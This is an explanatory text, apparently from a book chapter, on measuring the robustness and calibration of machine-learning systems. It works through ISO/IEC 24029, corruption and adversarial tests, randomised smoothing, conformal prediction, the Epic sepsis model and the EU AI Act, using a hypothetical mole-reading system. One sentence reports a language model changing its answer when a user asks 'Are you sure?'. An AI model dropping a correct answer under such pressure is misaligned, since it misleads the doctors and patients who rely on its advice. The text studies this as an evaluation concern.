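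The best-known official definition leaves most of these choices open. It comes from ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary of AI terms published jointly by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness Properties* follows that standard in defining robustness as the ability of systems to maintain the performance their developers intended "under any circumstances". The same vocabulary defines performance only as a "measurable result" (ISO/IEC, 2022). The definition therefore gives a vague target, no tolerance and an unlimited domain.

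No useful system could meet such a definition literally because, as Freiesleben and Grote point out, every model's performance drops under some conditions. Tamponi and colleagues object that abstract definitions give developers no practical guidance, and they ask for separate answers to "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The standards bodies now seem to accept the point. In December 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft standard on statistical tests that repeats "under any circumstances" but adds that this general goal involves several related properties. The draft requires developers to document the conditions the system is meant for and the unusual conditions they test.

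### Blur, noise and compression

Photographs can have many kinds of accidental damage, such as blur, sensor noise and heavy compression. To measure the effect on a model, developers apply each kind of damage to ordinary test images at several levels of severity and record the model's error rates.

Mean corruption error combines the results into one number. For each kind of damage $c$, developers add up the system's error rates $E$ over the severity levels $s$, divide by the same sum for a reference network, and then average the ratios over all $C$ kinds:

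$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}}{\sum_s E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}}.$$

The reference model keeps one very difficult kind of damage from dominating the average. The usual version for web photographs uses 15 kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity, and its reference model is AlexNet, a network from 2012. The table gives invented error rates for the mole-reading system and an older reference model, averaged over the levels.

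| | Undamaged | Blur | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole-reading system | 8% | 29% | 12% |
| Reference network | 30% | 50% | 34% |

The ratios are 58% for blur and 35% for compression, so the mean corruption error is about 47%. The new system makes fewer than half as many errors as the reference, but it is also much better on undamaged photographs. Blur adds 21 percentage points to its error rate and 20 to the reference's, while compression adds 4 to each. If stability means losing little accuracy when photographs are damaged, the new system is no more stable than the reference. Researchers can check for this by subtracting each system's error rate on undamaged photographs before they divide, which here gives a figure slightly above 100%.

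### A second hospital and different patients

Hospitals differ in ways that developers do not always think to simulate. Freiesleben and Grote describe a pneumonia model that relied on hooks at the edges of X-ray images, a cue that would mislead it in other clinics. They also describe a model for diabetic eye disease that performed as well as certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many images because the lighting was poor.

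The simplest measure is accuracy at a site that supplied none of the training data. A drop from 92% to 84% shows that there is a problem, but not whether the camera or the patients caused it. Developers could find out by photographing the same lesions with both hospitals' cameras. If the system is right on 92% of them with the first camera and 91% with the second, the camera accounts for little of the drop, and the second hospital probably has harder lesions. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft calls two inputs that differ in only one respect a "minimal pair".

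An average for a whole site can still hide a badly served group. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group has the lowest:

$$\min_{g}\; \Pr\bigl(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \text{group } g\bigr).$$

Suppose the mole-reading system is right on 63% of lesions on very dark skin, and these make up 5% of the developers' test set. To reach 92% overall, it must be right on about 93.5% of the rest. In a practice where half the patients have very dark skin, its overall accuracy would be about 78%, even if its accuracy within each group stayed the same.

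The ISO/IEC draft treats a comparison of subgroups within the intended population as an analysis of performance, and a change in the mix of groups as a robustness concern. By this standard, the 63% isn't a measure of robustness, but it explains why the system isn't robust to a move to that practice, and a hospital needs the figure however it is classified.

Worst-group accuracy is hard to measure well because the worst-served groups are often small. With 60 patients in the group, the margin of error around 63% is about 12 percentage points either way. Choosing the lowest of many figures also tends to make accuracy look worse than it is. If ten groups of 60 patients each have a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest measured figure will average about 72% by chance alone. Developers can avoid this by naming the group of concern in advance, or by measuring the lowest-scoring group again with new patients.

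### The worst photograph within a small distance

An adversarial attack is a change designed to make a system fail. Freiesleben and Grote mention noise, invisible to people, that made a model classify harmless moles as malignant with high confidence.

Such small changes can have large effects because they add up across many inputs. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a model multiplies each number by either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get the logit for melanoma. An attacker who moves every number by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, in the direction that increases the logit can raise it by 5.9. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the logit by about 0.015. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows why good results on random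 noise are no evidence of safety from attack.

The usual measure is accuracy on the worst input within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$, often called adversarial or robust accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\bigr].$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ a photograph, $y_i$ its true label and $\delta$ the change. The model succeeds on a photograph only if no permitted change leads to a wrong answer. More generally, the attacker may pick any input from a set around the original. Users may be unsure exactly which changes to guard against, and *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) accounts for this in its theory.

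Nobody can try every change, so researchers search for ones that make the model fail. In a common method, projected gradient descent, they calculate which way to move each pixel to increase the model's error, take a small step, pull the photograph back if it exceeds the permitted distance, and repeat. A weak search finds too few failures and makes the model look safer than it is. If a model is right on 92 of 100 photographs and the search finds changes that cause errors on 40 of those, its adversarial accuracy is at most 52%, and a better search might lower that figure.

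Common defences also tend to work only against certain attacks, according to Freiesleben and Grote. They note that attacks matter a great deal for self-driving cars but hardly at all for an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. A family doctor has little reason to deceive her own mole-reading system, so she should probably care more about blurry images than about attacks.

### Testing and proof

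Tests can't rule out failures on inputs that nobody tried. If a developer rotates a photograph by 1,000 random small angles and the model's answer never changes, the failure rate for random angles is probably below 0.3%, but an attacker might still find an angle that changes the answer. In its standard on formal methods, ISO/IEC (2023) likewise says that statistics can demonstrate robustness but that proving it takes some form of formal analysis.

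A formal method takes a mathematical description of the network and a precise requirement, such as "every rotation of this image by up to 5 degrees still gets the label 'car'". It then tries to prove that the network meets the requirement or find a counterexample, but it may do neither.

One such method, abstract interpretation, calculates with whole ranges instead of single values. Suppose a very simple model classifies a lesion as melanoma whenever $3a - 2b$ is positive, where $a$ is its darkness and $b$ its roundness. For a lesion with $a$ between 0.55 and 0.65 and $b$ between 0.45 and 0.55, the lowest possible value is

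$$3 \times 0.55 - 2 \times 0.55 = 0.55.$$

This is above zero, so the answer is melanoma for all of the infinitely many combinations. If the ranges were four times as wide, the lowest value would be −0.2, and the combination that produces it would be a counterexample.

With many layers, the ranges can become too wide to be useful. For example, if two units in a network always have the same value, between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a method that keeps only the two ranges allows for any difference from −1 to 1. The calculated output range may then include wrong answers that the network would never give, so the method can neither prove the requirement nor find a counterexample.

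Most proofs are also local, meaning they cover small changes to one photograph and don't extend to the next patient's. ISO/IEC notes that local properties are easier to specify than global ones, which must hold for all possible inputs.

### The randomised-smoothing radius

Randomised smoothing avoids the analysis of a large network by changing how the system answers. The system makes, say, 1,000 copies of a photograph, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, classifies all of them and gives the most frequent answer. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.5$, on the scale where each value runs from 0 to 1, and the network classifies 925 of the copies as melanoma. Allowing for chance, the developers can be 99% confident that the true share, $p$, is at least 90%. The smoothed system's answer then stays the same for every change to the original photograph smaller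 than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) = 0.5 \times 1.28 \approx 0.64.$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, 90% of the curve lies below about 1.28, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

The formula works because moving the photograph by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. However the network behaves, the share of copies classified as melanoma can't fall below

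$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

At $r = 0.64$, this is $\Phi(0)$, or 50%. Until then, melanoma has a majority and no other diagnosis can overtake it.

The theorem is exact, but the 90% is estimated from a sample, so the certificate has up to a 1% chance of being wrong. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed system, not the original network, and requires 1,000 classifications per photograph.

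A radius of 0.64 is tiny for a photograph. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, it allows each to change by less than half a step on the 255-step brightness scale. Brightening the whole image by 5% of the scale produces a change of about 19, which is about 30 times the radius. The certificate guarantees robustness to invisible tampering, but not to blur or a different camera.

More noise can increase the radius, but it also hides the lesion. If the developers doubled $\sigma$ to 1 and the share classified as melanoma fell to 75%, the radius would be 0.67, barely larger than before. With enough noise, the system's most frequent answer may also be wrong.

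A system can't have the same guaranteed radius (the distance within which its answer stays the same) around every realistic photograph unless it gives them all the same answer. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves this on the assumption that one can turn any realistic image into any other by small steps, with every image on the way also realistic. Suppose one gradually turns a photograph of an ordinary mole into one of a melanoma, keeping each step within the radius. The second image must then have the same label as the first, the third the same as the second, and so on, until the melanoma is also labelled "ordinary mole".

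Hornischer's main theorem reaches a similar conclusion without the assumption about small steps. It starts from four principles that each seem desirable, one of which is that every trustworthy behaviour is robust. He concludes that requiring a single fixed range for all inputs is too strong, and that letting the range vary between inputs is too weak because it could be tiny where it matters. He considers a probabilistic version a promising start. Photographs near the boundary between two diagnoses will always have small radii, so in practice a developer could refer those to a doctor instead of trying to make every answer stable.

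### The same question in other words

For a language model, similar inputs can be different wordings of one question. A doctor might ask "Does this mole need a biopsy?" or "Should I biopsy this mole?", and the model should give the same advice either way. Researchers could test this by asking a chatbot 100 medical questions, each in five wordings.

| Result over the five wordings | Questions | Right answers |
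|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 60 | 300 |
| Right three times | 30 | 90 |
| Wrong every time | 10 | 0 |

Average accuracy is 390 out of 500, or 78%. Worst-case accuracy, which counts a question only if the model gets every wording right, is 60%. Consistency is the share of questions that get the same answer in all five wordings. If eight of the ten questions the model always gets wrong receive the same wrong answer every time, those eight errors raise consistency from 60% to 68%.

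Adding wordings can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it. A model with an independent 80% chance of answering each wording correctly would get two out of two right 64% of the time, but five out of five only 33% of the time. Published figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of wordings, and preferably the same ones. Researchers should also repeat the original wording five times to measure how much the answers vary without rewording.

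The wordings must also have the same meaning. "Can this mole wait a month?" is not equivalent to the biopsy question, because the mole may need a biopsy but be able to wait a month for it.

ISO/IEC's draft includes some tests that a program can run without human judges. One swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, and another adds random web addresses to the end of social media posts. Neither change should alter the model's output. Other tests make changes that should affect the output, and check that it doesn't move far in the wrong direction. For example, adding a positive phrase to a review shouldn't make the model much less confident that the review is positive.

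A user's reply can also change a model's answer, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model could do well on every rewording in the table and still change its answer when a doctor writes "Are you sure?"

### What ISO/IEC 24029 covers

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. The first part, an overview (ISO/IEC, 2021), divides the methods into statistical, formal and empirical, with field trials among the empirical methods. It recommends that developers state their goals and measures, plan and run the tests, interpret the results, and return to an earlier step if the system falls short. The second part, from 2023, covers formal methods, and the third, a draft from December 2025, covers statistical methods.

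The draft describes two main ways to judge robustness. Developers can measure how much performance drops between expected and unexpected conditions, or count how often the system fails a specific test, such as the one with typing errors. They must set the threshold before testing and justify it. Otherwise, a developer who found a 21-point drop on blurred photographs could then set the threshold at 25 points so that the system passes.

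The draft doesn't specify the threshold for a skin-lesion system or any other system. Tamponi and colleagues expect such general standards to leave too much to the developer's interpretation. They make the same complaint about Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust. They propose adding standards for particular fields, along with a shared collection of tests that developers can extend. This would help with skin-lesion systems, because a dermatology standard could specify cameras, skin types and levels of blur. The series also covers only neural networks, although other kinds of AI fail too.

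Under the draft, developers should test a system repeatedly over its life. Moving a network to a phone, for example, can mean storing its numbers less precisely, so developers should check that the thresholds still hold afterwards. Once the system is in use, they must regularly collect representative data and retest the system, more often where the risks are higher.

### A report card for the skin-lesion system

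The invented results for the mole-reading system make up a short report card.

| Test | Accuracy | Drop in percentage points | Errors per 100 lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own test set | 92% | – | 8 |
| Second hospital | 84% | 8 | 16 |
| Blurred images | 71% | 21 | 29 |
| Worst-served group | 63% | 29 | 37 |

The average of the four accuracies is 77.5%, which doesn't describe any actual clinic. If 20% of a practice's photographs are blurred and the rest resemble the test set, the system will be right about 88% of the time, or about 79% if 60% are blurred. The lowest accuracy on the card, 63%, matters most to patients in that group and doesn't measure how the system performs on anyone else.

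A single figure also can't show which of two systems is more robust. A rival system might score 89% on its test set, 86% at the second hospital, 80% on blurred images and 58% for its worst-served group. It would lose less accuracy than the original at the second hospital and on blurred images, but more in the worst-served group. A practice with bad cameras should prefer the rival, while one with good cameras and many patients from that group should prefer the original.

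A single case can also fall under more than one test. A blurred photograph of a patient from the worst-served group might be much harder than either figure suggests, and the card has no row for that combination. The ISO/IEC draft requires developers to test meaningful combinations of changes as well as each change separately.

Accuracy also counts all errors equally. Suppose 8 of the 16 errors at the second hospital are missed melanomas, but only 3 of the 29 on blurred images are. Using the earlier harms of 20 for a missed melanoma and 1 for a needless biopsy, the total harm per 100 lesions is 168 units at the second hospital and 86 on blurred images. The harm is about twice as high at the second hospital, even though accuracy is also higher there.

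### Stable answers that are wrong

A system that labels every lesion "benign" is perfectly stable, because no blur, attack or new camera will change its answer. Freiesleben and Grote therefore consider a robustness analysis meaningful only if the model already performs well under its original conditions. They also give an example in which stability is itself a fault. Saliency maps are meant to show which parts of an image a model relied on, but some barely change when the model does, so they can't be accurate.

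A system's accuracy can also stay the same while its answers change. If it is wrong on 8 of 100 lesions before a change of camera and on 8 different ones afterwards, its accuracy is 92% both times, but 16 of its answers have switched between right and wrong. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that using accuracy to measure robustness lacks a theoretical justification, and proposes a different measure. Developers need to know both how accurate a system is and how consistent its answers are, since it can give the same wrong answer before and after a change.

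ISO/IEC's draft seems mistaken, for a similar reason, in suggesting that lower entropy across a model's predictions, meaning higher confidence, is a sign of greater robustness. Doubling a network's logits lowers the entropy without changing any of its answers, so a developer who followed this suggestion could reward overconfidence.

### When robustness costs accuracy

Improving robustness sometimes lowers accuracy under the original conditions. Networks learn any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people can't see or that hold only in one place. Suppose the doctors at the dermatology clinic put a ruler beside lesions that worry them. A model that learns to look for rulers will do better there than elsewhere. If the developers crop the rulers out of the images, accuracy might fall from 92% to 89% on their own test set but rise from 84% to 87% at the second hospital.

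Freiesleben and Grote report that defences against attacks may reduce ordinary accuracy because they leave the model fewer predictive features to use, though researchers dispute how effective the defences are. Tamponi and colleagues cite evidence that batch normalisation, a common technique for training networks, improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness isn't universal, since large and diverse training sets can make a system more robust to variation without giving up useful features.

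### Benchmarks and real clinics

The damage in benchmarks is artificial. A program can blur every photograph by the same amount, but a family doctor's photograph of a restless child in a dark room may be blurred, poorly lit and taken from an unusual angle all at once. Developers may also train on the kinds of damage in the benchmark, which can raise the score without preparing the system for other kinds.

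ISO/IEC's draft recommends that developers list the changes they expect in the intended setting, such as different lighting. It also recommends collecting failures from real use and adding the changes nobody expected to the list.

Even a careful field trial can't cover everything, because using a system may change the cases it receives. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a hospital that uses a model to decide which COVID-19 patients to treat first. Some patients distrust the algorithm and go elsewhere, so the remaining patients differ from those the model was trained on. Retraining it on the new patients can start the cycle again.

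## Whether uncertainty estimates hold up when conditions change

A drop in accuracy at a new hospital does less harm if the system's confidence drops with it. Suppose the mole-reading system averages 90% confidence at one hospital and is right 90% of the time there. At a second hospital, it is right only 70% of the time. The table compares two versions of the system at the second hospital.

| | Average confidence | Right answers | Errors the doctor expects in 100 | Errors she gets |
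|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 70% | 70% | 30 | 30 |
| Version 2 | 88% | 70% | 12 | 30 |

Neither version's accuracy is robust. But a doctor can use Version 1 fairly safely by sending more lesions to a dermatologist, and the hospital would notice the 20-point fall in confidence before any biopsy results came back. Version 2's confidence falls only from 90% to 88%, which looks harmless.

Version 1 would be more useful still if it also had good discrimination, so that the doctor could tell which answers to check.

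### Calibration on damaged photographs

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They trained networks on images, text and online advertising data, and estimated confidence using methods including plain softmax scores, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks and a Bayesian approximation. They tested each method on photographs with 16 kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity.

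Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the damage increased. Temperature scaling gave a low calibration error on slightly damaged photographs, but the error rose significantly on badly damaged ones. This is because developers fit the temperature to one set of conditions. For example, a system might be right on 90% of the clear photographs it scores at 90%, but on only 70% of the blurred photographs it gives the same score.

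Ensembles had the lowest calibration error on badly damaged photographs, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the standard one, so the ensembles' advantage doesn't seem to come from size alone.

The best method on ordinary data was not always the best under shift. On handwritten digits, the Bayesian approximation had the lowest accuracy on ordinary images but by far the best Brier score on heavily rotated or moved ones. A developer who compared methods only on ordinary images would probably have rejected it.

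### Larger and newer models

Ensembles are hard to use with today's large models. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) leaves them out of its discussion because the computing resources they need grow in proportion to the number of networks. According to the paper, most methods for vision-language models, which handle images and text together, instead use a single model's outputs or train a small extra module.

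*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) proposes another calibration method and tests it on damaged photographs. It reports a lower calibration error than most rival methods at every level of damage. It also reports good results for Llama3-8B, a small language model from 2024, fine-tuned on one set of questions and tested on three others. The developers ran these tests on their own method, and its calibration error could still grow with the damage while staying below that of most rivals.

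Some methods try to identify a model's wrong answers instead of correcting its scores. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this using information from ImageNet's training photographs. Its method outperformed competing methods when the class labels shifted. According to the paper, however, a collection of naturally difficult photographs, very different from the original ones, shows the limits of error detection that relies on data.

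### When the coverage guarantee lapses

The 90% guarantee of conformal prediction holds only if new patients are exchangeable with the held-out cases. If the new cases are harder, the prediction sets leave out the true diagnosis more than 10% of the time, as happened with Zhang and colleagues' corrupted images.

A change in the mix of patients is enough to cause this. In the earlier example, the sets contained the correct diagnosis for 93% of light-skinned patients and 63% of dark-skinned patients, who made up a tenth of patients overall. In a practice where half the patients have dark skin, coverage would fall from 90% to 78% if nothing else changed.

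Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured how changed conditions affect coverage, using 1,503 records of noise from aircraft wing sections. They set a coverage target of 90% and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits of the data. Coverage averaged 90.2% when the test cases resembled the held-out ones, but fell to 82.2% when the researchers sampled the test cases so that certain types of record were more common.

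Coverage can stay above its target when the questions change. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2025) set thresholds for vision-language models on one set of questions and used them on another. With a 90% target, average coverage was 92.8% on the new questions, compared with 93.5% on the original ones. But thresholds from one exam-style test, MMMU-Pro, gave only 83% coverage on a related test, MMMU. The paper describes the overall result as strong generalisation, which is fair for the average, but a hospital with 83% coverage would still fall short of the target.

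### Reweighting the held-out cases

If developers know how the mix of patients has changed, they can correct for it. Tibshirani and colleagues weight each held-out case by how common such cases are among new patients, divided by how common they are among the held-out cases. In the practice where half the patients have dark skin, compared with a tenth of the held-out cases, each held-out case from a dark-skinned patient gets a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$, and each one from a light-skinned patient gets $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$.

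The threshold is then the lowest score for which the held-out cases scoring at or below it make up at least 90% of the total weight. To be safe, the total also includes the new patient's weight, as if her score were infinitely high. In the wing-section test, this raised average coverage from 82.2% to 90.8%, although the researchers used the true weights, which they knew because they had created the shift.

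Reweighting makes the held-out set less informative, because a few cases count for a great deal. With weights $w_i$, a common estimate of the effective number of cases is

$$\hat{n} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For 1,000 held-out cases in the example, this comes to 360. Rare groups make the problem worse. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one group has a weight of about 21 and everyone else has a weight of about 0.99. Under any guarantee that depends only on the largest weight, the held-out set counts as about 21 times smaller than it is.

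The method also has three requirements that a clinic may not meet. First, developers usually have to estimate the weights, which takes many new photographs, though these don't need diagnoses. Second, the held-out cases must include every kind of new patient, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) states formally. If the dermatology clinic saw no dark-skinned patients, the method has no such cases to give more weight to. Third, the same photograph must carry the same risk of melanoma in both places.

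That last condition fails in the earlier example of moving from the dermatology clinic to the family practice, where malignant lesions looked the same but were much rarer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a version for this situation that bases the weights on the diagnosis. Malignant cases, which fell from 30% to 2% of lesions, would get a weight of 0.07, and benign cases would get 1.4. The developers need to know how common melanoma is in the practice, and neither version is enough if the appearance of melanomas changes too.

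### Adjusting after every miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, don't try to work out what has changed. Their system checks whether each set contained the true answer and adjusts the next one. If $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\alpha_t$ the working rate that determines the current threshold, and $\gamma$ the step size, then

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

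where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose the target miss rate is 10%, the step is 0.05 and the working rate starts at 0.10. A miss lowers the working rate to $0.10 + 0.05 \times (0.10 - 1) = 0.055$, which makes the next set longer. A hit raises it to $0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.105$, which makes the next set slightly shorter. Nine hits offset one miss, so the working rate settles only if about one set in ten misses.

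A large step adapts quickly but makes the sets erratic. With a step of 0.05, three misses in a row push the working rate from 0.10 to −0.035, so the next set lists every possible diagnosis. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their experiments.

They prove that the long-run error rate reaches the target however the data change. With a starting rate of 10%, the share of misses after $T$ cases is within

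$$\frac{0.9 + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

of the target. With a step of 0.05, this is 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 19 points after 100. A practice that photographs 100 moles a year would therefore get very little assurance in the first year. The guarantee is also only an average over time, so the sets could still miss far more often for one group of patients.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a method with a fixed error rate failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method kept coverage close to 90%. They examined 12 stocks and chose to show results for four because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method performed well on all 12.

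Share prices are an easy case because the true answer arrives every day, whereas biopsy results are slow and cover only some patients. If the system updates only on those patients, it may adjust in the wrong direction. Doctors mostly biopsy patients whose sets include melanoma, and those sets usually contain the true diagnosis. The dangerous misses are melanomas whose set contained only "ordinary mole", and many of those patients go home without a biopsy. The system therefore records mostly correct sets, raises its working rate and makes the sets shorter.

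### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to detect inputs that the system shouldn't try to classify, such as a rash, a tattoo or a rare tumour that never appeared in training. A detector scores how unfamiliar each photograph is and sends those that score above a threshold to a person. The score may be based on low confidence, disagreement in an ensemble, or the photograph's distance from the training photographs in the network's internal representation.

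Low confidence is the simplest sign that an input is unfamiliar, but it often fails. Softmax divides 100% among the known diagnoses and leaves nothing for "none of these". If a network has learned that darker and more irregular patches are more likely to be melanoma, a photograph of an ink stain could get a higher melanoma score than any real melanoma. When Ovadia and colleagues tested digit-reading networks on images from an entirely different dataset, most of the methods gave confident answers. *Trust Issues* (2020), a study of patient records, reports that uncertainty estimates do not enable reliable detection of unfamiliar medical data.

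Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs can produce mostly false alarms when those inputs are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 photographs are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. It flags 18 unfamiliar photographs and 49 ordinary ones, so only about 27% of its warnings are right.

The system may still classify an unfamiliar photograph correctly. A new camera, for example, may change the colours in every picture without affecting accuracy. But the family practice's lesions could look just like the clinic's and raise no warnings, even though the system's "malignant" answers have become much less reliable.

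### The same answer with different confidence

Someone who tampers with a photograph can also change the confidence without changing the answer. The answer depends only on which logit is largest, while the confidence depends on the gaps between them. With logits of 3, 1 and 0, the earlier example gave "melanoma, 84%". If a small change to the image reduced the first logit to 1.2, the answer would still be melanoma, but the confidence would fall to 47%.

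This would count as a success in a test of adversarial accuracy. In use, falsely low confidence could overwhelm dermatologists with referrals, and falsely high confidence could leave a wrong answer unchecked. Randomised smoothing doesn't fully solve the problem. In the earlier example, the answer was guaranteed not to change within a radius of 0.64, but a change of half that size could still reduce the share of noisy copies classified as melanoma from 90% to about 74%. A hospital that refers cases below 80% would then refer the altered photograph but not the original.

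A language model's stated confidence can change with the wording of the question. A vaguer question should lower the confidence, as it did in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle, but a rewording that keeps the meaning should not change it.

Developers can check whether confidence estimates hold up with the same five-wording test they use for answers. Suppose a chatbot recommends a biopsy every time, but its confidence is 92%, 90%, 88%, 85% and 70% across the five wordings. When the wording stays the same, its confidence is always between 88% and 91%. The advice is consistent, but under a rule that refers any case below 80% confidence, whether this case is referred would depend on how the doctor phrased the question.

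### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic had developed it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

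In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They measured discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

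Epic and the Michigan team evaluated the model differently, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to the change of site alone. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when clinicians intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition.

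*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) analysed 77,582 Michigan hospital stays in three ways and showed how much the timing matters.

| Scores included | Discrimination |
|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Scores before clinicians began testing or treating for sepsis | 0.47 |

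The model's inputs included antibiotics, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Before doctors acted, the model did no better than guessing. These earlier scores also draw on less information, which may explain part of the drop in performance.

In a study of nine hospitals, the Epic sepsis model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

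Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. The table shows the score at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases, and the share of flagged patients who had sepsis.

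| Health system | Discrimination | Score needed | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but the same score still means different things at different sites. At these thresholds, a score of 25 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three.

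The improvement may be smaller than it looks. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that Epic trained the second version on the Sepsis-3 definition, which Wong and colleagues also used to judge both versions. That definition counts only patients who receive tests and antibiotics for a suspected infection, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order them makes the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis, and the alert more likely to be scored as correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was limited, because recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the new version was introduced. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

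### What monitoring would have shown

The number of alerts is the simplest thing to monitor, because counting them requires no diagnoses. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that when COVID-19 reached the United States, daily sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43% while patient numbers fell by 35%. That is 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. Michigan paused its alerts after nurses reported the increase. Many of the remaining patients were sicker than usual, so some of the extra alerts were probably justified. A jump in alerts shows that something has changed, and someone then has to find out whether the model is still accurate.

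A hospital could also have checked each alert against the patient's eventual diagnosis. Sepsis usually becomes apparent during the hospital stay, so staff could have learned from a few months of records that only about one alert in eight was right. To find the missed cases, they would have had to review every patient with sepsis, including those who never triggered an alert. They could have checked the scores' calibration too. Singh describes the score as the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours, so about 6% of patients with a score of 6 should develop it in that time.

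Whether monitoring reveals a problem depends heavily on the measure used. If Michigan had monitored discrimination using all scores until discharge, it would have found 0.87 and had no reason to worry. Comparing the time of each alert with the time of the first test or treatment would have shown that many alerts came too late to help.

For the mole-reading system, the practice could track average confidence, the length of the prediction sets and the number of unfamiliar photographs every week without waiting for diagnoses. None of these measures would reveal the problem with Version 2, whose confidence barely moved. Detecting that problem requires diagnoses, though about 25 would usually be enough to distinguish a gap between 88% and 70% from chance. The diagnoses would have to come from a random sample of patients, including some whom the doctor sent home and would need to call back for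 a second examination.

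## What laws and standards require

European medical-device law requires a diagnostic device to be accurate enough for its purpose and its manufacturer to state the limits of that accuracy. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, adds rules specific to AI. Its main requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles concern uncertainty and robustness: Article 13 covers the information that comes with a system, Article 14 human oversight, and Article 15 accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

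The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the person or organisation that uses it professionally. For the mole-reading system, the provider is the manufacturer and the deployer is the hospital or practice. The doctor who looks at the screen may only be an employee of the deployer.

### Article 13: the instructions

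Every high-risk system must come with instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must state the accuracy that the provider found in testing and that users can expect, the metrics used, and the system's robustness. They must also describe "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that could affect accuracy or robustness.

The provider of the mole-reading system knows that accuracy falls from 92% to 71% on blurred photographs, so the instructions must name blur as a problem. The wording doesn't clearly require the provider to include the 71% figure.

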